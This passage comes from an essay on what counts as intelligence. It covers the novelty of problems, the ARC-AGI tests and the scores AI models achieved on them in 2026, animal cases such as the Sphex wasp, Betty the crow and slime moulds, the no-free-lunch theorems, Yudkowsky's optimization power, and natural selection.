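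An unsolved research problem is the easiest case to judge, because nobody knows the answer and so nobody can have supplied it. Chollet and colleagues mention that the physicist Steve Hsu obtained a new result in quantum physics using an AI system in which one part proposed steps and another checked them. They add that such systems succeed where their training covers the field well and something can check the answers. This limits the range of problems the systems can solve, but the result is still new. Human physicists also need years of training, and nobody concludes from this that the training contained their discoveries.

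### The regress objection

It is less clear how to treat ordinary problems, which always resemble earlier ones in some way. *Intelligence and Competency*, an unsigned essay from the Orange County Science Institute, argues that any problem can be described as either familiar or new, so whether it counts as new depends on the description someone chooses. The essay calls this the novelty regress.

Whether a problem counts as new depends on how it is described. When a plumber finds a leaking joint in a house she has never visited, nobody has repaired that particular joint before, but plumbers repair leaking joints every day. Even the moon landing, which was new in the 1960s, can be described as travelling from one place to another, which people had always done. If any new problem can be reworded as an old one, newness seems a poor test.

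But some descriptions are more useful than others. A plumber who is told that a problem is "a leaking joint" knows what to do, because she already has a procedure for leaking joints. Describing the moon landing as "travelling from one place to another" was almost no help to the Apollo engineers in working out how to get there. A description makes a problem familiar in the relevant sense only if it comes with a solution that the solver can use. So novelty depends on what the solver already has, and a problem is newer the more of its solution the solver has to work out.

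To be useful, this reply needs a way to estimate the degree. Witmer proposed counting how many people succeed at a problem and how many fail. One example was a formboard with eleven blocks, which no two-year-old had ever completed. About a quarter of three-year-olds passed, as did no more than half of four-year-olds and nearly all six-year-olds. Witmer therefore considered the formboard a good test of intelligence at about age four, but not a test of intelligence at six. If everyone in a group passes, either the problem is too easy or some of them already knew the solution.

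The failure rate measures difficulty, which is not quite the same as novelty. Most adults would fail to multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, although they learned the method at school. Witmer partly allowed for this by watching how people failed. Fewer errors indicate greater intelligence, "provided the errors are not too few", because a child who makes none may have met the problem before.

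The designers of a recent AI test compare solutions instead. The test is a collection of small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designers wanted every game to differ from the others. To check a pair of games, they tried to write one program that could play both, and compared its length with the combined length of two separate programs. If the joint program was at least 50 percent shorter, they considered the games too similar. With L for the length of a program, games A and B are too similar if

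L(A and B together) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B)).

For example, suppose each game takes 200 lines of code on its own. If a single 190-line program can play both, the second game is hardly a new problem for anyone who can play the first. If the joint program needs 350 lines, the games share only a little, and a player who has mastered one still has to learn most of the other. When the separate programs are equally long, the rule rejects a pair only if a program of that length or shorter can play both, so it excludes near-duplicates but allows games that are less similar.

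This measure is imperfect because the length of a program depends on the programming language and the programmer's skill, and the 50 percent threshold could have been set differently. But it answers the objection that novelty is only a matter of wording, because calling both games "puzzles" doesn't make the joint program any shorter.

*Intelligence and Competency* makes two further objections. The first is that if intelligence were only the ability to solve new problems, people would seem to use less of it as they became better at their work, because experts rely on memory. A chess master, for example, relies on something like 50,000 to 100,000 remembered patterns. This is a stronger objection to Witmer's definition than to the practical criterion, which requires a thing to solve some unforeseen problems, however many familiar ones it also solves. The second objection is that nobody has a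 full record of what a person, an animal or a machine has met before. That is true, and it can make it very hard to establish whether a particular problem was new, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether it was.

The two researchers from the survey can now describe their disagreement more exactly. A system that writes a working program from familiar techniques is working as human engineers mostly do, with parts that someone else invented. Its training supplied the techniques, but not the choice of techniques or the way they fit together. The task was new to the extent that choosing and fitting them was hard.

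### A wasp and a crow

Colvin thought that ants, bees and wasps adapt to their surroundings almost entirely by instinct. The standard illustration is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which hunts crickets to feed its young. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of a burrow, leaves it there while inspecting the burrow, then comes out to pull it inside. This behaviour is taken as instinct, although it looks like careful planning, because if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp inspected the burrow every time.

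If the story is accurate, the wasp has a ready-made routine for a problem its ancestors met constantly, but cannot adjust it when somebody interferes. Popular books by Dean Wooldridge, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the wasp famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless repetition.

In a 2013 article, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to the nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported a wasp that repeated its inspection about forty times. But Fabre also tried the experiment on another colony, where the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later writers mostly left this out. A second inspection is also not obviously stupid, since something might have crawled into the burrow while the wasp was busy with the cricket.

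*Sphex* is therefore a weaker example of purely rigid behavior than it seemed. Fabre's more flexible wasps still don't come close to the criterion, because they only dropped one step from a routine they already had. But the story does illustrate a way to look for intelligence in an animal that does something impressive, which is to change one detail that its ancestors could have relied on and watch what it does.

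The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported an experiment at Oxford with two New Caledonian crows, a species that uses tools in the wild. The crows had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube and could choose between a straight wire and a hooked one. When the male took the hooked wire away, the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and pulled the bucket up. In later trials with only straight wire, she did this nine times out of ten. This looked like an invention, because nobody had taught Betty to bend wire and crows do not find wire in the forest.

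In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows, given plant stems, often bend them while making tools. They fix one end in place and pull the other sideways, much as Betty did. Betty had also been caught in the wild, so she may have already known how to bend material or been born inclined to do it.

This makes Betty's problem less new, but it was still partly new, because the wire was unlike anything in the forest and Betty had to apply the behaviour to it at the right moment. In 2016 the researchers learned more about what crows do anyway. People who know little about an animal's usual behaviour tend to find the animal inventive, and people who know little about a machine's training tend to find the machine inventive for the same reason.

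### How the ARC-AGI tests try to exclude preparation

Someone who designs a test for machines has an advantage over someone who studies crows, because the designer can invent the problems and keep them secret. Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in enclosed shapes, or to continue a pattern until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

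Chollet and colleagues say that it should not be possible to prepare for any of the tasks in advance, and they try to ensure this in three ways. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers does not help. The official scores come from tasks that AI developers have not seen. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly all children have by about age four and which includes the idea that objects persist and some elementary counting. This last precaution meets Colvin's condition, because differences in schooling should matter much less if a test uses only what everyone has had the opportunity to learn.

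The designers were trying to measure fluid intelligence, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell defined as the ability to solve novel problems. *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* finds the idea of cognitive flexibility in both this definition and Stern's.

Machines did badly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by searching through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. Chollet also mentioned that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks. This was allowed, but it meant that o3 had already seen puzzles of this kind, even if the rule behind each test puzzle was new to it.

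A harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. By then developers could prepare for the puzzles without having seen them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents similar tasks, solves them, checks the solutions, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of tasks, a private task is likely to resemble one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta, although the prompt had given it only numbers and had not mentioned ARC-AGI or its colours. Gemini's training data must have included ARC puzzles, though not necessarily the private ones.

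ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment to discover both. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided resemblances to existing video games. They also tested the games with players that chose moves at random for up to a million steps, and required that these players beat no level after the introductory one.

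The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with humans. This penalises a player that tries everything, which partly answers Wang's worry that people do not call a solution intelligent if a program found it by exhaustive search. But the score doesn't count thinking as an action, so a system that has understood the rules can still search through thousands of sequences of moves internally and then play only the best one.

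Ordinary people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. Chollet argued at the time, as The Decoder reported, that general intelligence means being able to face any new task and solve it independently, and that specific training on a wide range of tasks is something else. The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, includes these:

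| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
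| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model needed on each level with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline was the median number of actions among those who finished the level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. It wrote itself notes in a shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what they did and which moves to make next.

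Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. It scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that developers made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. This seems right, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no hints about the game, and the human players could remember their own reasoning too.

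A high score on one kind of new problem does not reliably predict a high score on another. In the table, Inkling 2 Small solved more than four fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of ARC-AGI-3. It may have had a lot of practice with grid puzzles, or it may be good at finding rules and bad at exploring. A poor harness can also lower a score, as Astra's results show.

The private games were presumably new to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had not supplied solutions to them. But everyone in the field had known since March what kind of games they were, and developers could have let their models practise on similar ones. The individual games were therefore unforeseen, even though their general format was known. One can ask little more of most human examinations, and this is enough to satisfy this part of the criterion. LeCun's denial that current AI solves new problems was already doubtful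 when he made it and is now very hard to defend.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Its games cover a limited range of problems, since they are small and have fixed rules and a fixed goal, unlike most of life.

### The bee, the beaver and the engineer

Yudkowsky illustrates range by comparing bees and beavers with human engineers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human engineer can look at a hive and a dam, understand how they work, and build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger.

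Natural selection prepared bees to build hives and beavers to build dams. Bees make honeycomb very well, and an engineer who tried to make it from wax would probably be clumsy. But the engineer can learn from either animal's work and use the result to build something that neither of them builds, such as a suspension bridge, which natural selection prepared nobody to build.

Covering many subjects and solving new problems are separate requirements, although they often go together. Deep Blue could handle new positions, but only in one game. A museum guide device with recorded answers about history, cookery and football would cover several subjects but could not answer a question its makers had not anticipated. An engineer can do both, which is why people readily call engineers intelligent.

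A mathematical result counts against the stronger claim that the engineer can solve any kind of problem, a claim Descartes made about reason.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s the mathematicians David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, no method of learning or searching is better than any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose there are three boxes, a, b and c, and each contains either a 0 or a 1. There are eight ways to fill them (in mathematical terms, eight functions from three inputs to {0, 1}):

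| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A player opens box a, finds a 1, and has to guess what is in box b. Only columns 5 to 8 are still possible. Box b contains a 0 in two of them and a 1 in the other two, so either guess is right in two cases out of four. The player does no better by assuming that neighbouring boxes tend to match, or that they tend to differ, than by tossing a coin. Opening box b doesn't help with box c either, because two columns are then left, one with a 0 in box c and the other with a 1. If every way of filling the boxes counts equally, the contents of the opened boxes don't help the player predict what is in the rest.

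Now suppose that whoever filled the boxes never switched between 0 and 1 more than once from left to right. This excludes columns 3 and 6. If box a contains a 1, columns 5, 7 and 8 remain, and box b contains a 1 in two of the three. A player who guesses that neighbours match is therefore right two times out of three, while a player who guesses that they differ is right one time in three. The first player's method is better only because the boxes follow a pattern that suits it.

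No system can do better than chance over all possible problems, so a system can only be general over some class of them. Anyone who calls a system general has such a class in mind, even if they don't specify it.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because nearly all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern. With 100 boxes, there are 2^100 ways to fill them. A way of filling them has a pattern, in one useful sense, if a short computer program can produce it. There are fewer than 2^80 programs shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one filling in a million (2^80 / 2^100 = 1 / 2^20) has a program that short. The world people live in, by contrast, is full of patterns. For example, unsupported objects fall today as they did yesterday, and most tigers resemble other tigers.

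Yudkowsky describes the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in orderly universes. This domain is a tiny part of what is mathematically possible, but it includes bridges, vaccines and chess. When people say that the engineer can solve many kinds of problems, they mean problems of this sort.

### Are humans specialised?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., 2026) draws a different conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising things. People feel general because they do not notice what they cannot do.

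Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. They argue that he plays badly on any objective scale, since it is fairly easy to write a program that beats him, and that he seems brilliant only because other people play worse. Some animals also have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system has limited energy for learning. A system that uses all its energy on a few tasks will probably do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many, and a system that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each.

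They would therefore replace general intelligence as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and to do useful things that humans can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

The chess example shows that humans have a low ceiling at chess compared with machines, but generality concerns how many kinds of problem people can solve, not how well they solve one kind. Carlsen loses to a chess program, but he can also learn a language, cook dinner and find out why the car won't start, and the program can do none of these. Goldfeder and colleagues more or less concede that humans have this range when they say that humans can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

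They are right that people can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, so can everything else, including any adaptable machine that their programme might produce. No learner adapts quickly to patternless problems, because there is nothing in them to learn. If "general" meant "good at every possible problem", it would apply to nothing, and people would have no use for it. They use it in a more modest way. A general hospital does not treat every possible illness, and patients understand what the name means. (Hassabis defends human generality on other grounds, by comparing the brain to a Turing machine.)

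Their definition is relative too, because it covers anything "important" and somebody has to decide what is important. The uncle and the teacher in Usenge had to make much the same kind of decision about what was worth a child's time.

Goldfeder and colleagues' emphasis on adaptability is still an improvement on asking only what a system can do today. We can measure how quickly a system learns a new task, and this is a better guide to how it will cope with the unexpected than a list of its present skills. The practical criterion already allows for this, since generality includes the problems that a system can learn to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues are also right that nobody should limit the list of problems to those that humans are good at. A machine that could not recognise faces but could learn chemistry, navigation and law would have a considerable range.

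The argument from resources is sound for problems that people can foresee. If a company knows that it will need to predict how proteins fold or play chess, a specialised system will often be cheaper and better. But people have to know what a problem is before they can build a specialised system for it. When a new coronavirus appeared at the end of 2019, there were no specialists in COVID-19, and the people who developed the vaccines had gained their expertise by working on other diseases.

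## Intelligence and undirected natural processes

The practical criterion also requires that a thing reach its solutions by steering toward them. Yudkowsky explains steering by comparing an asteroid with a tiger. A large asteroid heading for Earth could do far more damage than any animal, but people who spot it early enough can deflect it, and it will then stay off course. Perhaps all they need is black paint, which changes how sunlight warms the rock and so, very slightly, how it moves.

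A tiger follows its prey when the prey runs or dodges, and waits underneath if the prey climbs a tree. Each disturbance changes the tiger's path, but the tiger still pursues the same prey. A human can beat the tiger, though, by coming back with poisoned meat, because tigers have neither evolved nor learned to deal with that.

Poisoned meat is a slightly unfair test, since people die of poisoned food too, although people who know there is a poisoner can employ a taster or look for the culprit. Rats that survive a small dose also tend to avoid the bait afterwards, which is why exterminators prefer slow poisons that rats don't connect with the food. Animals can therefore steer well against some disturbances and badly against others.

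### Returning to a target

One way to test for steering is to disturb a process and see whether it still arrives at the same result. Alex Flint builds this test into the definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

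Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in and knocks down a wall, they rebuild it, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. A satellite fails the test in the same way as the asteroid, because a small push puts it in a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Billiard balls in motion also fail, because moving one changes where they come to rest.

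The definition also addresses a puzzle that Daniel Filan had raised against earlier definitions. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so it may seem to be optimizing something. Flint answers that the water is in the target region from the start, and that nothing brings a molecule back if it gets out.

However, a ball in a valley meets the definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way down. So does a growing tree, which may sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Flint accepts both results because the definition requires no mind or intention and allows for degrees. If someone builds a barrier halfway down the slope, the ball stops there. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the valley with the robot in it can withstand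 more kinds of disturbance than the valley alone.

William James drew a similar contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers it, they just press against the card. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds another way round. James considered pursuing a fixed end by varying means to be the mark of a mind.

By this standard, rainwater steers very little. It will follow a new channel downhill, but it collects behind a dam. An engineer who wants water on the other side can dig a tunnel or install a pump. The disturbance test is therefore most informative when the disturbance blocks the usual route. The test is hard to apply to something that gets its answer in one step, such as a program that solves an equation by algebra, because there is no half-finished answer to disturb.

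### Optimization power and twenty switches

Yudkowsky's own measure concerns how improbable the result is. The optimization power of a process depends on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, by its own order of preference:

optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers a process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, and 2/8 = 1/2², so the result counts as 2 bits of optimisation.

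Now suppose that a machine runs best when each of its 20 two-way switches is in the correct position. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and only one has every switch right. Hitting it is worth 20 bits. But people can get there in very different ways:

| Method | Expected trials | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guess whole settings at random | 1,048,576 | Whether the setting is exactly right |
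| Change one switch at random, keep improvements, repeat | About 59 | Whether each change made things better or worse |
| Test each switch once | 20 | The same, plus a record of which switches are done |

The figure of 59 is for a typical random start, with ten switches right and ten wrong. Half the switches are wrong at first, so it takes two trials on average to pick one of them. With nine wrong it takes 20/9 trials, and the last wrong switch takes 20. The total is 20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 59. Testing each switch once avoids the wasted repetitions. No method could reliably succeed in fewer than 20 trials with this feedback, because an answer of "better" or "worse" supplies at most one bit.

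The two faster methods depend entirely on that feedback. If the machine ran only when every switch was right, like a combination lock, someone with 19 correct switches would learn no more than someone with none, and changing one switch at a time would be no better than guessing. Both methods also depend on the switches acting independently. If the best position of one switch depends on the position of another, a person who tests each switch once may finish with the wrong setting.

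All three methods score 20 bits, although only the first is stupid. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) objected that exhaustive search is usually the best method if one ignores the number of trials. Yudkowsky's essay proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used. The guesser then gets 20 bits for about a million trials, while the person who tests each switch gets one bit per trial. Exhaustive search does steer toward a solution, but it uses far more trials than necessary, which helps to explain why, as Wang observed, people are reluctant to call it intelligent.

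Counting resources also helps separate intelligence from wealth. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another essay by Yudkowsky, pointed out that rich and powerful people can achieve improbable goals too. If two generals win the same battle, the one who needed fewer troops was probably the better general. But the comparison requires a common unit for troops, time and money, and there is no obvious one.

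The number of bits also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If springs hold each switch up 90 percent of the time, and the correct setting is all up, chance produces it with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so reaching it counts as about 3 bits instead of 20. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argues that working out these default probabilities is the whole problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly outside small, formal domains. The concept is still useful for explaining how the tiger differs from the asteroid.

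### Does everything want something?

To calculate optimization power, we have to know what the process prefers. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that, without some limit on the preferences we consider, we could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. If a gust of wind leaves the 20 switches in a jumble, someone could insist that the wind preferred exactly that jumble and achieved it with 20 bits of optimization power.

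The philosopher Daniel Dennett faced the same objection about beliefs and desires. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

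The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time, and on chess computers. It even works a little on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be "tricked" into taking a second-best one, which was useful advice for protecting a water pump. But the stance also predicts with perfect accuracy that a lectern will stay put if we suppose, as in Dennett's example, that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there.

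Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would not move. Yudkowsky gives Hanson a similar answer in terms of message length. A claim about what something wants is worthwhile if it shortens the full description of what the thing does, including the claim itself. After the wind has set the switches, describing the result takes 20 bits. Describing the setting that the wind supposedly wanted also takes 20 bits, so the claim saves nothing, and it doesn't help predict the next gust. "Kasparov wants to win" is a short message that helps predict the outcome of hundreds of games.

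A short description is not enough, though. If a coin always comes up heads, "it always comes up heads" is just as good as "it wants to come up heads". Yudkowsky suggests that talk of goals helps when people cannot predict the intermediate steps but can predict the narrow range in which the process will end. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related condition, that no single mechanical explanation covers the same behaviour. A thermostat fails this condition because it closes its switch in the same way every time, so a mechanical description covers everything it does. An animal meets it because it gets food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. These behaviours all lead to food, but no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours.

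Flint and Dennett therefore agree about the asteroid and the tiger but can disagree about simple cases in between, because Flint looks at how a system behaves and Dennett at what someone gains by describing it in a certain way. For example, the ball in the valley meets Flint's definition, but saying that it wants to be at the bottom adds nothing to saying that it rolls downhill.

This may seem to make goals depend on the observer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had treated a thing as an intentional system only relative to somebody's strategy for predicting it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, without needing to mention beliefs.

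Dennett replied in 1981 that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. Suppose a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home with his boss. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. If the Martian doesn't notice that the car would also have arrived by many other routes, it has missed something real about the husband that has no counterpart in the lectern.

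### Soap films

Some physical processes appear to solve problems that are hard for computers. One such problem is finding a Steiner tree, the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points. The network may include extra junctions between the points. No known method is always both exact and fast for large numbers of points. According to computer-science folklore, dipping two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water produces a soap film that forms the shortest network within seconds.

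Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued from this that all problems in a large class, known as NP, must have fast solutions. Others objected that a soap film might settle into a network that was short but not the shortest possible. One participant in the online discussion wanted to believe that nature was smarter than people thought, and offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment showing otherwise.

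In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Scott Aaronson describes running the experiment with two glass plates, copper rods for pegs and a tub of soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. It was less reliable with more pegs, and Aaronson got entirely different networks by dipping the same arrangement of pegs twice. Some networks contained triangular bubbles, which never occur in a Steiner tree, and some failed to connect all the pegs. A film sometimes started as a poor network and slowly relaxed into a better one, which could take around ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

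A film between four pegs at the corners of a rectangle can get stuck in a network that isn't the shortest. If the rectangle measures 10 by 12 centimetres, the shortest network has a central strip parallel to the long sides, with two branches at each end, and is 12 + 10√3 ≈ 29.3 centimetres long. A similar network with its central strip parallel to the short sides is 10 + 12√3 ≈ 30.8 centimetres long. Any small change makes the second network longer, so surface tension holds the film there. Aaronson compares this to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could end up lower if it first rolled uphill but never does.

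A film that someone disturbs gently will spring back, so it passes a weak version of Flint's test. But it springs back to a bad network just as readily as to the best one. A person with a pencil can draw both networks, measure them and choose the shorter. The film's shape depends only on the forces on it at that moment, and nothing in the process compares one network with another. The film therefore fails the criterion's requirement of steering, except in the weak sense in which a rolling ball steers, and it also fails the requirement of generality. (Some natural systems can in principle carry out any computation, but that is a different question from whether they steer.)

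### Slime moulds in mazes

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a harder case. It is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can grow large enough to see. It crawls in search of food without a brain or nerves. In *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported that it can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. Some of the researchers later asked in *Times Higher Education* whether this made it intelligent.

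The mould solved the maze differently from a rat. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), a follow-up paper, explains that the cell already filled the whole maze when the researchers put food at two points. The parts in dead ends then shrank until only a single tube remained, along the shortest route. The paper suggests that a simple mechanism, interacting rhythms within the cell, may account for this. The process resembles the shrinking of a soap film more than it resembles exploration. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023) points out that researchers never gave an individual mould the same maze twice, so the experiments also provide little evidence about learning.

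The mould has also formed networks comparable to the Tokyo railway system in cost, efficiency and resistance to faults. According to *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, the mould builds them without central control, by reinforcing the routes it prefers and removing redundant ones. This is remarkable for a cell, but the researchers had already turned railway planning into a feeding problem by putting food where the towns would be.

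Another experiment comes closer to James's test with Romeo and the wall. Scientific American's *How Brainless Slime Molds Redefine Intelligence* describes how a researcher named Reid put a U-shaped barrier between slime moulds and their food. A mould that simply moved toward the food would have stayed in the trap, as iron filings would. Twenty-three of the 24 moulds reached the food. A mould leaves slime behind as it crawls, and it can use this trail to tell where it has already been. When Reid coated the dish with slime beforehand, only eight of 24 reached the food.

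The slime trail records where the mould has already been, and the mould uses it to leave a route that has failed. A soap film has nothing like this. The mould's use of the trail is a modest form of steering, and arguably of representation, so the mould is not a clear example of an undirected process. *On Having No Head*, a review of cognition in organisms without brains, calls the mould a "base case" for understanding goal-directed activity. The mould falls short of the criterion mainly because its range is narrow. It finds and connects food, which its ancestors also had to do.

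### Natural selection

Natural selection is the hardest case for the criterion because it cannot be excluded as too narrow in range. It produced eyes, wings and venom as well as the tiger. It also produces solutions to problems that nobody could have anticipated. In the 1970s, for example, Japanese researchers found bacteria living on by-products of nylon manufacture, which had not existed before the twentieth century.

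Natural selection works much like the second method with the switches. Random mutations change organisms, and the changes that help them reproduce tend to become more common. Each trial takes all or part of an organism's lifetime, and the only feedback is how many descendants it leaves. Nothing in the process represents an eye before eyes exist, and mutations do not occur because an organism needs them.

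Natural selection can also get stuck, like the rock in the crevice. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes do not have this flaw. An engineer could move the nerve fibres on paper, but natural selection would have to move them through a series of eyes that all worked well enough for their owners to survive.

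Yudkowsky once thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, the first blind and the second able to look ahead. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes how a plot device in an unfinished science-fiction story changed his mind. The device restricted what could happen in the future without thinking or evolving. This third example led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which narrows the future to a small range of possible outcomes.

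By this definition, natural selection is a powerful optimization process that operates in many domains. But Yudkowsky calls it unbelievably stupid by human standards, because it has to experiment on real organisms. He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that one graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. The student does this by using general principles to reject whole classes of possibilities at once, not by running the same experiments faster.

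This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The asteroid does not optimize, and Deep Blue optimizes in only one domain. Natural selection works across domains, but so inefficiently that Yudkowsky describes it as design with an intelligence of zero. It would be more accurate to call its intelligence extremely low, because any process that achieves some optimization with finite resources scores above zero on his measure, and because keeping improvements works far better than guessing, as the switches show.

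Yudkowsky argues that producing human beings does not show that natural selection is very intelligent, because a maker's ability is distinct from the ability of what it makes. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not have beaten Kasparov at chess themselves.

Natural selection does not always optimize, either. *Optimization* mentions that one gene variant can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a similar cycle among side-blotched lizards in California. Aggressive males take territory from mate-guarding males, mate-guarding males keep out males that sneak in, and sneaking males succeed against aggressive males, who have too much territory to watch. Each type becomes common in turn. No type is best overall, so the population has no target to approach.

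### The view that evolution can learn

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that the contrast between blind evolution and intelligence is too sharp. A learning program can use past experience to do better in new situations without seeing the future, and they think evolution can do the same.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose that 10 percent of a population carries a variant that leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as the other 90 percent. In the next generation its share is

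(0.10 × 1.5) ÷ (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.15 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 14 percent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same number for a hypothesis that starts at 10 percent and fits the evidence 1.5 times as well as its rival. Natural selection thus changes a population's composition the way a rational gambler revises her odds.

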